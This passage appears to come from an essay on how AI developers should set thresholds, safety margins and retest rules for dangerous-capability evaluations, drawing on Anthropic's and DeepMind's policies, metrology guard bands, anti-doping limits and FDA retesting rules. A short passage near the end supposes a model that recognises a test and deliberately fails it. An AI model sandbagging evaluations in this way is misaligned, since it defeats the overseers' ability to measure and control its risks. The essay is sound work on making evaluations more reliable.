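False alarms matter even when missing a danger would be very harmful. While a company holds back a safe model, people lose the benefits it would have brought, such as finding security flaws or speeding up medical research. These losses are hard to measure. Koessler and colleagues note that shipping regulators have used company revenue to estimate benefits, but they add that revenue may not reflect benefits such as fundamental scientific advances.

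Safeguards also take staff time. Holden Karnofsky led Anthropic's February 2026 policy rewrite and explained it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He credits the old policy with making the company much better at resisting jailbreaks. But he worries that its focus on preventing theft of model weights may have led Anthropic to neglect many small, ordinary security improvements. If so, the effort to meet one threshold left the company more exposed elsewhere.

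People may also stop listening to warnings. Karnofsky expects that if one company slowed down without compelling evidence of danger, others would mostly see it as "crying wolf". He has no measurements to support this, and the study of two hurricanes mentioned earlier found no such effect after one false alarm. But an AI developer could raise many false alarms. If 10% of models are dangerous and a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cost rule puts the cutoff at 50, and about two-thirds of the alarms are false. Each alarm is still justified, but regulators and other companies may mainly notice that most are false. A developer should include any loss of trust when weighing the harm of a false alarm.

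A developer could reduce this harm by wording its alarm carefully. If it says "we can't rule out that this model is dangerous" rather than "this model is dangerous", its warning remains true even if the model turns out to be safe. But a more careful warning is also less persuasive. Anthropic found that its uncertainty about biology was enough to justify its own precautions but made a weak case for action by the rest of the industry.

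### The case for a strict line

Legal scholars distinguish rules, whose content is set before people act, from standards, whose content a court or regulator decides afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. A cutoff score is also a rule. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) gives "Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" as a possible principle. That wording leaves a court or regulator to decide nearly all of the content afterwards.

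A strict line is predictable, so a developer can start building stronger safeguards months before a model reaches the score that triggers them. Outsiders can also check whether the developer followed its own rule. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. Without such specific thresholds, Anterola and colleagues argue, a company can adopt weaker ones while claiming to be as careful as its competitors, which then come under pressure to weaken theirs.

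The main advantage of a line is that the developer can commit to it before knowing the result. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies have strong incentives to decide in hindsight that a risk is acceptable. If pressure to launch led even honest staff to halve their estimate of the odds of danger in every close case, then at a nine-to-one cost ratio they would stop acting on scores of 45 and 46. A company could also reach the wrong decision without bias. If it bears the full cost of a false alarm but only a tenth of the harm from a missed danger, then under the cost rule it should act only when the probability of danger is above 53%. From its own point of view, it would then be right to act on a score of 51 but not 49.

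Small case-by-case exceptions also tend to accumulate until the threshold no longer has any effect. If a company excuses a score of 51 because it is barely over the threshold, it can use the same argument for 52 when the next model arrives.

Defenders of judgement reply that a company can also change the line. When Anthropic dropped its implied commitment to pause, a commenter on the LessWrong version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. The criticism is fair for a voluntary policy, but changing a published rule has consequences that quietly reinterpreting a test result does not. Anthropic had to explain itself in public, and some people lost trust in its other commitments.

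### The case for judgement

Other evidence can matter much more than a few points on a test. In the earlier example, learning that a test had used weak elicitation raised the probability of danger after a score of 49 from 40% to 84%. That multiplied the odds by nearly eight, while the pressure in the example above only halved them. A developer that followed a cutoff of 50 and ignored the weak elicitation would make a much worse mistake than one whose staff were somewhat biased but considered all the evidence.

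For some dangers, nobody knows where to set the threshold. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) finds no clear consensus on which abilities would let an AI system escape human control, or on how strong they would have to be. Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk estimates inform decisions but not determine them until the estimates become more reliable.

A strict line can also distort the evidence, because when the result alone settles the decision, people who want a particular decision have a reason to influence the measurement. Anthropic's old policy would have required a pause or slowdown if a model crossed one of its higher thresholds before the company had adequate safeguards. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s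 RSP v3.0*, regret the loss of the pause commitment because a real pause would have been a credible warning. They still think dropping the commitment openly was better than keeping one the company would not follow.

The counterargument is that judgement is subject to the same pressure, with fewer constraints. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the new approach as relying on "reasonable-to-us arguments". Considering all the evidence helps only if staff look equally hard for evidence on both sides. Anthropic did not do this when it followed up its staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6.

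Part of this disagreement comes from treating "strict" and "simple" as the same thing. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes how detailed a law is from when someone decides its content. A simple cutoff catches some safe models and misses some dangerous ones because it ignores relevant facts, not because the developer chose it in advance. Before the test, a developer could write a more detailed rule that sets a minimum level of elicitation, lists the other evidence that counts, and limits how far each kind can change the decision.

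In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose a rule of this kind for regulators. Developers would have to list and justify the assumptions behind their tests, such as that testers had brought out the model's full ability. They would have to stop work if the probability of danger was too high or the justifications were inadequate. This would prevent a company from passing because its test was weak. But Barnett and Thiergart believe that developers can't yet justify many of these assumptions, so a regulator that applied the rule strictly might halt a lot of safe work.

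Detailed rules take a lot of work to write, and that work is easiest to justify when the rules will apply to many similar cases. There are few frontier models, and each differs from the last, so no developer can anticipate all the evidence that will matter. Judgement is therefore most useful for unexpected evidence, while preset rules are better for questions that come up with every model, such as whether a score of 51 is close enough to a threshold of 50 to ignore the difference.

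How well a strict line works also depends on what happens when a model crosses it. Karnofsky thinks such commitments work best when the target is ambitious but achievable. Anthropic's earlier threshold pushed its staff to build the required safeguards, which they were able to do. But they saw no realistic way to meet the security requirements they expected at the higher thresholds without something close to a pause, so the company had a strong reason to conclude that its models had not reached those thresholds. A line with a smaller penalty, or with measures that increase in steps, gives a developer less reason to dispute the result.

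## How wide should a safety margin be?

A developer that would rather restrict a safe model than miss a dangerous one should act at a score below the one that marks real danger. The gap between those two scores is a safety margin, and its width should depend on how large the test's error could be. Laboratories that check electrical parts or waste water against fixed limits have standard rules for setting such margins. AI evaluations need a wider margin than those rules give, because testers may have missed some of a model's ability and because the model may improve before the next test.

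### Guard bands

Suppose a laboratory measures the mercury in a sample of waste water and gets a result just under the legal limit. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a joint guide from the main international measurement bodies, distinguishes the tolerance limit *T*, the highest true value allowed, from the acceptance limit *A*, the highest measured value that passes. If the laboratory uses the same number for both and the result falls almost exactly on it, the decision to pass or fail the sample has about a 50% chance of being wrong.

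To accept fewer bad samples, the laboratory can set the acceptance limit below the tolerance limit. The gap is called a guard band:

$$w = T - A$$

Laboratories usually make the guard band *w* a multiple of the expanded uncertainty *U*, which is about two standard errors. If *w* equals *U* and the errors follow a normal distribution, a sample that passes has at most a 2.3% chance of being over the limit, and the chance is that high only when the measured result is right at the acceptance limit.

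ILAC, the international association for laboratory accreditation, lists several common widths in its *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019). The last column below applies them to the earlier 100-question test, assuming that danger begins at a true success rate of 50%. The standard error is then five percentage points and *U* is ten.

| Guard band | Highest chance that a passing item is over the limit | Cutoff on the 100-question test |
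|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50 |
| 0.83 *U* | 5% | 42 |
| *U* | 2.5% | 40 |
| 1.5 *U* | 0.16% | 35 |
| 3 *U* | less than one in a million | 20 |

The same result can pass with a narrow margin and fail with a wide one, so the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) expects a laboratory and its customer to agree on the decision rule before testing. An AI developer that set its margin after seeing a score near the threshold could choose whether the result counted as a pass.

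Basing the guard band on the uncertainty also rewards more precise tests. With 400 questions instead of 100, *U* falls to five points and the cutoff rises from 40 to 45, so fewer safe models fail. A fixed margin of ten points would not reward precision, and it would be much too small for a 20-question test, where *U* is 22 points. Some regulators leave out the guard band and require a precise test instead. One rule for measuring instruments limits *U* to a third of the largest error the instrument is allowed to have.

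### Margins that protect the person tested

Police and anti-doping authorities put the margin on the other side of the limit, because they want clear evidence before they punish anyone. In an OIML example, a radar gun has a standard error of 2% and the speed limit is 100 km/h. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, police should issue tickets only for readings of 107 km/h or more.

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) allows athletes small amounts of some drugs. For these drugs it sets a decision limit above the permitted threshold:

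$$\text{decision limit} = T + 1.645\,u_{\max}$$

Here $u_{\max}$ is the largest standard error that the agency accepts from a laboratory. The multiplier 1.645 makes it at least 95% certain that an athlete over the decision limit is really over the threshold. WADA's *Izšķiršanas robežas apstiprinātā eksogēno sliekšņa vielu daudzuma noteikšanai ar analīzes metodēm* (2020), the Latvian text of these rules, gives a threshold of 1.00 microgram per millilitre for the asthma drug salbutamol and a maximum standard error of 10%. The formula gives 1.16, which the agency rounds up to 1.20. (A newer version has replaced these rules, according to ONAD Monaco's *WADA publishes four 2022 technical documents for laboratories*.)

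A laboratory that finds 1.15 micrograms reports the sample as negative, but also recommends that the authority handling the results consider the finding when planning future targeted tests. An AI developer could do the same with a narrow pass, by keeping the verdict and putting the model on a list for closer testing.

The decision limit is still a sharp cutoff. In one of WADA's worked examples, a cannabis test gives a reading of 216.7, and the decision limit, adjusted for concentrated urine, is 216. The rules require rounding the reading down to 216, which does not exceed the limit, so the athlete passes.

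If AI developers used WADA's formula, the cutoff on the 100-question test would be 58. A model that scored 57 would pass, despite about a 92% chance that its true success rate was above 50%. That much benefit of the doubt makes sense for an athlete who faces a ban, but not when a missed danger would do far more harm than a false alarm. Putting the margin on the safe side, at the same 95% level, would lower the cutoff to 42.

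Most doping tests have no decision limit, because they look for substances that are banned in any amount. *Are doping tests in sports trustworthy?* objects that the result then depends on the laboratory, since some have more sensitive equipment. Without a published cutoff, the verdict of an AI evaluation can likewise depend on who tests the model and how hard they try.

### Three parts of a margin for AI

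The guard-band formulas assume that the laboratory has already corrected for every significant systematic error it knows about. AI testers usually can't make these corrections, because they don't know how much of a model's ability their tests failed to bring out. Their results also go out of date faster, because a model in training may become much more capable within a month, while a resistor's resistance will stay nearly the same.

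A margin for an AI evaluation therefore has to cover sampling error, missed ability and growth before the next test. One way to combine them is

$$m = b + g + k\sqrt{u_s^2 + u_b^2 + u_g^2}$$

where *b* is the number of points that better elicitation would probably add to the score, and *g* is the expected growth before the next test. The three *u* terms are the standard errors of the score, of *b* and of *g*. The multiplier *k* depends on how much risk of a missed danger the developer will accept, and 1.645 corresponds to 5%.

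The expected shifts *b* and *g* are added in full because both make the model more dangerous than you would expect from its score. The uncertainties combine as squares because, if they are independent, they are unlikely to all be at their worst at once.

Suppose that the threshold is again a true success rate of 50% with full elicitation, and that a developer uses 100 independent questions, so $u_s$ is 5. In the past, outside experts with more time have scored about five points higher than the developer's own staff, give or take three. Scores have also risen by about four points with each doubling of effective compute, a measure of training computation that also counts improvements in algorithms. If the developer tests at every fourfold increase, or two doublings, it should expect eight points of growth between tests, give or take two. These figures are invented, but a developer could estimate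 all of them from its own records. The margin is

$$m = 5 + 8 + 1.645\sqrt{5^2 + 3^2 + 2^2} \approx 23.1$$

The developer should therefore act at a score of 27. If the margin allowed only for sampling error, the cutoff would be 42, and a model that scored 35 would pass. But with better elicitation, that model would probably score about 40 today and 48 by the next test, and there would be about a 37% chance that it had crossed the threshold by then.

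The formula also shows which improvements to the testing would narrow the margin most.

| Testing programme | Missed ability | Growth | Allowance for uncertainty | Total margin | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 5 | 8 | 10.1 | 23.1 | 27 |
| 400 questions | 5 | 8 | 7.2 | 20.2 | 30 |
| Half the elicitation gap and its uncertainty | 2.5 | 8 | 9.2 | 19.7 | 31 |
| A test at every doubling | 5 | 4 | 9.7 | 18.7 | 32 |
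| All three changes | 2.5 | 4 | 5.1 | 11.6 | 39 |

Quadrupling the number of questions is often the easiest change to make, but it helps least in this example because it does not change the two expected shifts.

The relative severity of the two mistakes affects only *k*. If the developer will accept a 10% risk, *k* is 1.28 and the cutoff rises to 30. At 1%, *k* is 2.33 and the cutoff drops to 23. A developer that considers both mistakes equally bad would set *k* to zero but still need a margin of 13 points.

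### Anthropic's buffer and Google DeepMind's alerts

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, set numbers for the part of the margin that covers growth between tests. The company planned to test its models at every fourfold increase in effective compute. It designed the tests to trigger below the level of ability it was worried about, aiming for a gap equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute. A model that fell just short of the trigger in one test could therefore have its effective compute increased fourfold before the next test and still be below the dangerous level.

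Fourfold growth alone could use up most of that sixfold buffer, leaving a factor of 1.5 for everything else. At four points per doubling, the whole buffer would be worth about 10.3 points, and growth would take eight of them. The remaining 2.3 points would have to cover noise and missed ability, which need about 15 points in the example above. Anthropic planned to check every three months whether better fine-tuning or software tools had made its models more capable, and it already considered its cutoffs conservative, but the fixed buffer still gave little protection against weak elicitation.

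The policy also treated a narrow failure as the normal outcome, with a model just reaching the trigger while still below the level of real concern. Anthropic would then pause the model's training and deployment unless the stronger safeguards were ready. If the company later found that it had underestimated a model already in use, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected the buffer would usually make withdrawing the model unnecessary.

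The "sufficiently far" test replaced the fixed buffer in October 2024 and stayed in use until the 2026 rewrite. As part of the test, staff had to informally forecast how much further training and elicitation would raise the results before the next round of tests. The test covered more sources of error than the buffer's sixfold figure, but outsiders could no longer check whether the gap was big enough.

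Google DeepMind's alert thresholds have the same purpose as Anthropic's buffer. In its first framework, published in 2024, the company aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It promised early warning tests with an adequate buffer but did not say how large. In the example, a sixfold increase would add about 10.3 points between tests, so the margin would need to be at least that wide, plus an allowance for any error.

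The current framework gives no number either, and it lets staff move the alert threshold after an alert. Raising it is reasonable when closer testing shows that it was set too low. But each increase leaves a smaller margin for later models, so the company should explain which part of the old margin was unnecessary.

Testing more often is the simplest way to reduce the growth part of the margin. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for companies, though METR does not present it as its own recommendation. It schedules light tests at every doubling of effective compute, with further tests after each stage of later training and before the model gets new tools. The full assessment takes place before release and, with some exceptions, at least every six months for the most capable models on the market.

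### The European Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on the most advanced models, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires companies to include a safety margin whenever they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, the margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and allow for uncertainty.

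A safety margin should allow for uncertainty about three things. The first is the source of the risk, for example "capability improvements after the time of assessment", which is the growth part of the formula. The second is the assessment itself. The measure mentions weak elicitation and the accuracy of similar past assessments, and sampling error also belongs in this group. The third is the safeguards, which may fail because somebody gets around them, switches them off or subverts them.

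The formula above covers only capability scores, so it doesn't account for safeguards failing. Safeguard failures matter most after a model has failed a capability evaluation and the company is relying on its safeguards. If a company expects a filter to stop 99% of attacks, it could plan for 95% instead and ask whether the risk would still be acceptable with five times as many attacks getting through.

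Measure 4.2 also requires a company to act when it can reasonably foresee that a model's risks will soon become unacceptable. A narrow pass followed by rapid progress could be such a case. Measure 7.2 requires the company to give details of its margins in a report to the EU's AI Office, and to describe the conditions under which its argument for safety would no longer hold.

The Code sets no minimum width, so one company could consider two points appropriate and another 20. But if both broke their margins down into the same parts, the AI Office could see whether the first company had a better test or had assumed that its staff had found all of the model's abilities.

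### Objections to margins

A margin moves the line between passing and failing but doesn't remove it. With a cutoff of 27, scores of 26 and 27 are nearly the same evidence but lead to different actions, just as 49 and 51 did with a cutoff of 50. An arbitrary cutoff is much easier to accept at 27, though, because a narrow pass is less risky. On the assumptions in the example, a model that scores 26 has about a 4% chance of being over the threshold by the next test, while one that scores 49 has a 97% chance.

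Staff may also use the margin as an excuse. If they know the cutoff is conservative, they are likely to respond to a narrow failure by saying that the model isn't dangerous yet, as Anthropic did when Claude Opus 4.5 barely reached its cutoffs for AI research. This is harder to do if the developer has written down what the margin covers. To excuse a score of 27, it would then have to show that one part of the margin was too large, for instance because an outside team had tried hard and found no extra ability.

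It also helps to count each part of the margin only once. ILAC points out that published limits often have a guard band built in, so laboratories don't need to add another. If one AI team lowers the capability threshold to allow for weak elicitation and another lowers the cutoff for the same reason, staff have good reason to ignore some of the margin.

A guard band increases false alarms. OIML gives the example of a factory where ten out of every 100 resistors are outside the specification. With a narrow guard band, inspection passes 84 resistors, one of which is bad, and rejects 16, seven of which are good. Without the guard band, by the same calculation, it would accept about two bad resistors and reject about four good ones. The guard band therefore keeps one more bad resistor from reaching a customer, but throws away about three more good ones.

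A safety margin for AI can have much greater drawbacks. For example, a model that would solve 35% of the tasks with full elicitation has a true success rate of 30% on the developer's own test. It should reach about 43% by the next test, so it will probably still be safe, but with a cutoff of 27 the developer would flag it 78% of the time. The best solution is to improve the testing. With all three improvements in the table above, the developer would flag the same model less than 1% of the time, without accepting a higher risk of missing a dangerous one.

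The elicitation gap is the hardest part to defend, because nobody knows how large it is. It can be larger than any practical margin, as it was on Meta's cyber tests. But leaving it out of the calculation amounts to assuming that it is zero.

Developers could estimate how much an evaluation understates a model's abilities the way the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) estimates laboratory error. WADA bases most of its maximum standard errors on the results of quality checks involving many laboratories. AI developers could likewise ask several teams to test the same model independently and compare the best score with their own. They could also retest old models with newer tools and record how far the scores rise. Neither method would reveal an ability that no team or tool had yet brought out, so the estimate would be a minimum.

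If the estimated gap is very large, widening the margin no longer works. Suppose the gap in the example were 30 points, give or take ten, with everything else unchanged. The margin would be about 57 points and the cutoff would fall below zero, so even a model that solved nothing would fail. The developer would have to improve the elicitation or find a different test before it could rule out the danger.

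## When does running the test again help?

Running a test again reduces the part of the error that comes from chance. It helps most when the score is close to the cutoff and the testers decided beforehand how many runs to make and how to count them. Retesting only the models that fail can do harm. Showing that a model can't do something takes more attempts than many evaluations include.

### How many failed attempts rule out an ability?

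A model that succeeds on a share *p* of independent attempts will fail all *n* of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. To exclude a success rate of *p* at 95% confidence, testers need enough attempts to bring that probability down to 5%:

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

| Success rate to exclude | Attempts with no success | Attempts with one success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
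| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

Each number in the first column of attempts is roughly three divided by the rate. Working from trials to rates, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, notes that 20 trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 13.9%, and 50 trials with a rate of up to 5.8%. AISI often makes ten attempts at a cyber range. If all ten failed, that would rule out only success rates above 26%.

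The success rate a test should rule out depends on how often an attacker can try. If a model fails 59 times in a row, its true success rate could still be close to 5%. At that rate, it would succeed at least once in 20 attempts about 64% of the time, so the 59 failures give little reassurance about an attacker who can keep trying.

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) treats a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability as a one-sided test. Testers assume that the model's success rate is at or above the safety threshold, and reject that assumption only if the results would be very unlikely under it. With 100 questions and a threshold of 50%, they can rule the capability out only if the model answers 41 or fewer correctly.

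Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered, with too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims.

A small test can also fail safe models. If testers make 59 attempts and fail the model if any attempt succeeds, a model with a true success rate of 1% will fail 45% of the time. Allowing a few successes in a longer test reduces these false alarms without making it easier for a dangerous model to pass.

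Published results of zero successes often can't go straight into the formula. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares how developers counted such results. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and in a Gemini report, a challenge counted as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. Fifty-nine failures at one task can exclude a 5% success rate at that task, but not at hacking in general.

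### A sequential test, step by step

Testers can set a stopping rule in advance instead of a fixed number of attempts. The standard method is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. After each attempt, the testers compare how well two hypotheses explain the results so far.

Take a dangerous model to be one that succeeds on 5% of attempts and an acceptable one to be one that succeeds on 1%. After *s* successes and *f* failures, the ratio of the two probabilities is

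$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{0.05}{0.01}\right)^{s} \left(\frac{0.95}{0.99}\right)^{f}$$

The ratio starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 5, and each failure multiplies it by about 0.96. If the testers accept a 5% risk of either mistake, they stop and rule the ability out when the ratio falls to 1/19, and stop without ruling it out when the ratio reaches 19. (The 19 is 95% divided by 5%.)

A model that never succeeds passes after 72 attempts. One success adds 39 failed attempts to the number it needs, so it would pass after 112 attempts. A model that succeeds twice in the first eight attempts fails the test. The test requires more than 59 attempts without a success because it also gives a model that succeeds early a chance to pass.

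The sequential test needs about 112 attempts on average for a model with a true success rate of 1%. A fixed test that keeps both risks below 5% needs 181 attempts, with up to four successes allowed, so the sequential test uses 38% fewer. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report a similar reduction for their version, up to 40% on average when the model lacks the ability.

The reduction in attempts is smallest for close cases. A model with a true rate of 2.5% produces evidence that favors the two hypotheses about equally, so the test takes roughly 160 attempts on average, and sometimes more than 300. Testers therefore need a cap on the number of attempts and a rule for what to do when a model reaches it. If the results are still inconclusive at the cap, testers have not ruled out the ability.

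Other methods save more runs, but some are designed to estimate the score precisely, not to determine which side of the cutoff it falls on. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes an AISI tool that stops testing when its estimate is precise enough. In nine trials, the tool would have removed 57% to 97% of the planned runs while changing the scores very little. But by default it aims for an interval five percentage points wide, wherever the cutoff is. With a cutoff of 50%, it could stop at an interval from 47% to 52%, which includes the cutoff and so leaves a close case unsettled.

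When a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, a single success can matter a great deal, so Pilditch's tool delays stopping by treating the interval as five times wider than it is. A tester who stops when the results look good has no such protection against stopping too early. The error rates of a sequential test hold only if the testers follow the stopping rule they started with.

### Testing for many abilities at once

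Developers test for many dangers, and each test is another chance to make a mistake. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) gives the standard figure of about a 40% chance of at least one error across ten independent tests, each with a 5% error rate.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With ten abilities, each test has a permitted error rate of 0.5% instead of 5%, and ruling out a 5% success rate takes 104 failed attempts instead of 59. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also offer the less strict Simes correction, which compares the strongest result with 0.5%, the next with 1%, and so on.

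Whether a developer needs to correct for running several tests depends on what the results decide. If a model must pass all ten tests to avoid one common set of safeguards, a model with a single dangerous ability has only a 5% chance of passing them all. If each ability has its own safeguards, a model with five dangerous abilities has a 23% chance of going without at least one set it needs, so the correction is worth the extra attempts.

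Running more tests also makes a false alarm more likely. A safe model that takes ten tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, will fail at least one about 40% of the time. A developer could apply the Bonferroni correction here too, by requiring stronger evidence before it raises an alarm, but it would then miss more dangerous models unless it also did more testing. The phrase "corrected for multiple testing" doesn't specify whether the correction reduced false alarms or missed dangers.

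### What happens when only failures get a second chance

Suppose that a dangerous model passes a single run 30% of the time and a safe model passes 70% of the time. A developer that accepts the best of three runs lets the dangerous model through with probability

$$1 - 0.7^3 \approx 66\%$$

Taking the majority result of three runs reduces the probability to 22%. The last column of the table below gives the chance that a model is dangerous after it passes, assuming a 50% chance before the test.

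| Rule | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| Best of three | 66% | 97% | 40% |
| Majority of three | 22% | 78% | 22% |
| All three must pass | 3% | 34% | 7% |

The best-of-three rule would be rational for a developer that cared far more about false alarms than about missed dangers. But staff can adopt it without anyone announcing it. If they rerun each disappointing test "to check" and stop at the first pass, they are using the rule, even if the published policy describes a single run. Honest staff can do this unintentionally, because they tend to look for mistakes after a failure but not after a narrow pass. Anthropic's follow-up to its Opus 4.6 staff survey was selective in the same way.

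### The precedent in drug manufacturing

Decades ago, drug makers faced the same temptation to retest after a failure. Before they sell a batch, they test whether it meets its specification, for example that tablets contain 90% to 110% of the labelled dose. Running another test costs little compared with losing a batch.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took the generic drug maker Barr Laboratories to court in 1992, partly over its retesting. The government argued that every result outside the specification was a batch failure. In his 1993 opinion for the US District Court for the District of New Jersey, *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc*, Judge Alfred Wolin rejected that argument because the laboratory might have made an error. But he also held that retesting "cannot continue ad infinitum", and that a company must specify in advance, in its procedure, when testing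 ends. If the results are not satisfactory by then, the company has to reject the batch.

Wolin declined to set a single number of retests for all cases. He wrote in a footnote that passing three of four tests, or five of six, can't overcome an unexplained failure, but that passing seven of eight possibly could. Barr had to suspend production of 24 products that February, according to The Pink Sheet's *Barr Labs*. The FDA wrote parts of the ruling into its guide for laboratory inspectors.

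Drug makers may not keep retesting a product until it passes, a practice that the FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) calls "testing into compliance". The guidance, which isn't legally binding, sets out a procedure for handling a failed result. The laboratory first looks for an error, such as a spilled sample or a badly calibrated instrument. It may replace the original result only if it finds and documents an error. Otherwise it may retest up to a number of times fixed in advance, preferably with a different analyst who has at least as much experience. It has to report every result, including the original failure. The company has to investigate the failure even if it has already rejected the batch, since other batches may have the same fault.

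One example in the guidance fits Wolin's footnote. A batch scores 89.5%, below its limit of 90%, and then gets seven retest results of about 99%. The company finds no laboratory error and no problem in production. The FDA says the company might reasonably release the batch, but only after a full investigation, and that it should err on the side of caution.

AI developers should copy the procedure but not the number seven. Chemical tests are precise, so a good batch should pass seven times in a row. In the example above, a safe model with a 70% chance of passing each run would pass seven in a row only 8% of the time. The FDA says the number of retests may depend on how variable the method is.

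The FDA also warns companies not to average a failing result with its retests. Results of 89%, 90% and 91% average 90%, which meets the specification, even though the retests tend to confirm that the batch is weak. Averaging is acceptable when the test method set the number of repeats from the start, because the repeats then count as one test. Similarly, it is reasonable for a developer to pool runs of an AI evaluation if the number of runs was fixed in advance and the developer also publishes the separate scores.

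The guidance covers narrow passes in less detail than failures, but the FDA does say that a low result within the specification "should also raise a concern" and calls for caution in deciding whether to release the batch.

### A retest band

A developer can treat passes and failures the same way by rerunning the test whenever a score falls within a set range on either side of the cutoff. *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing AI that helps with healthcare decisions, returns "inconclusive" when the confidence interval includes the cutoff. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes the same third verdict for AI agents. But a developer eventually has to decide whether to release a model, so "inconclusive" should lead to a set amount of further testing and then to a decision.

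In the earlier 100-question example, with missed dangers nine times as bad as false alarms, the cutoff was 45, and another 100 questions were worth asking after any score from 41 to 50. That range can serve as the band. The rule would then work as follows:

1. A score of 40 or less passes, and 51 or more triggers the safeguards.
2. After any score from 41 to 50, the testers ask exactly 100 new questions, drawn from the same pool and with the same elicitation.
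3. They add the two scores together. A total of 95 or more out of 200 triggers the safeguards.
4. They publish both scores, whatever the decision, along with any run they discarded and the reason.

The table compares this rule with a single run and with a developer that retests each failure once and keeps the better result.

| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Safe models flagged | Models that need a second test |
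|---|---|---|---|
| One run, cutoff 45 | 1.8% | 54% | none |
| Retest failures only, keep the better result | 3.5% | 29% | 76% |
| Retest band, pool all results | 1.3% | 29% | 43% |

Retesting only the failures nearly halves the false alarms but doubles the missed dangers. The band reduces false alarms by as much, misses fewer dangerous models than a single run does, and needs far fewer second tests than retesting every failure. (The last column assumes that half of the models are dangerous.)

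The second run must use new questions, because repeating the old ones would not correct for a first set that happened to be unusually easy or hard. In drug testing, by contrast, the FDA is wary of taking a fresh sample from a batch that has failed. In both fields, someone could choose a favourable sample. An AI developer can prevent this by drawing both sets of questions at random before the first run and sealing the second until it is needed.

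The testers should also run the same checks for faults on passes and failures in the band, preferably before they know the score. If they check the logs for server crashes after a score of 46 but not after a 44, they will discard faulty runs on only one side of the threshold, which brings back the bias.

After a final score of 94 out of 200, the developer should allow a third round only if the plan included it and the error-rate calculation accounted for it.

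### What repetition can't fix

Requiring a retest when a score falls near the threshold reduces only the statistical uncertainty about a close pass. More runs don't correct weak elicitation or other biases. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats the ability a model shows in tests as only a lower bound on its true ability. The UK AI Security Institute advises that as results approach a threshold, developers should have less confidence in the argument that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability.

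Repeated attempts may also fail for the same reason. If a model recognises the test and fails on purpose every time, evaluators learn little more from 299 failures than from one. The formula for ruling out an ability would still put the model's success rate below 1%.

Some rates of harmful output are too low for any practical test to measure. Kaur compares a model that produces harmful output at a given rate with one that does so half as often. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 harmless answers can't halve the odds that the tested model is the worse one. Kaur argues that at such rates developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

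### Long agent tests

Long tasks are expensive to repeat. Bhardwaj puts a complex run by a leading model at $5 to $15, so 299 attempts at one task would cost about $1,500 to $4,500. Running a suite of 50 tasks with 100 attempts each would cost $25,000 to $75,000 each time. According to Pilditch, some tasks cost hundreds of dollars per attempt. At $300 an attempt, 299 attempts would cost about $90,000.

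The same problem arises with computing budgets. Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.6 billion tokens for their 60,000 attempts at programming tasks, or about 430,000 per attempt. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its cyber range, so 59 attempts could use 5.9 billion. A company that trains frontier models can manage this much computing, but an outside evaluator with a few days before release would find it harder.

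Evaluators can save resources by dividing a long task into milestones and starting the model from a prepared position at each. Google DeepMind researchers did this in 2024 for a four-step task, with ten attempts at each step. Two Gemini models failed all 40 attempts. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculated what evaluators can infer from such a record about an agent that keeps trying after deployment.

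How much the 40 failures tell us depends on whether the agent keeps its progress when it fails a step. If each failure sends it back to the beginning, it has to complete all four steps in a row. The failures then show, with 97.5% confidence, that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 185 attempts at individual steps. If it keeps its progress, the failures support that claim for only ten attempts. An attacker who can save a half-finished break-in and return to it later is closer to the second case.

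Both figures are based on the assumptions that the agent is no better at each step in real use than it was from the prepared position, and that it has no other route to the goal. The test doesn't check either assumption. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work that found that estimates built from milestones can be lower than the success rate on the whole task.

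## How can the response rise in steps?

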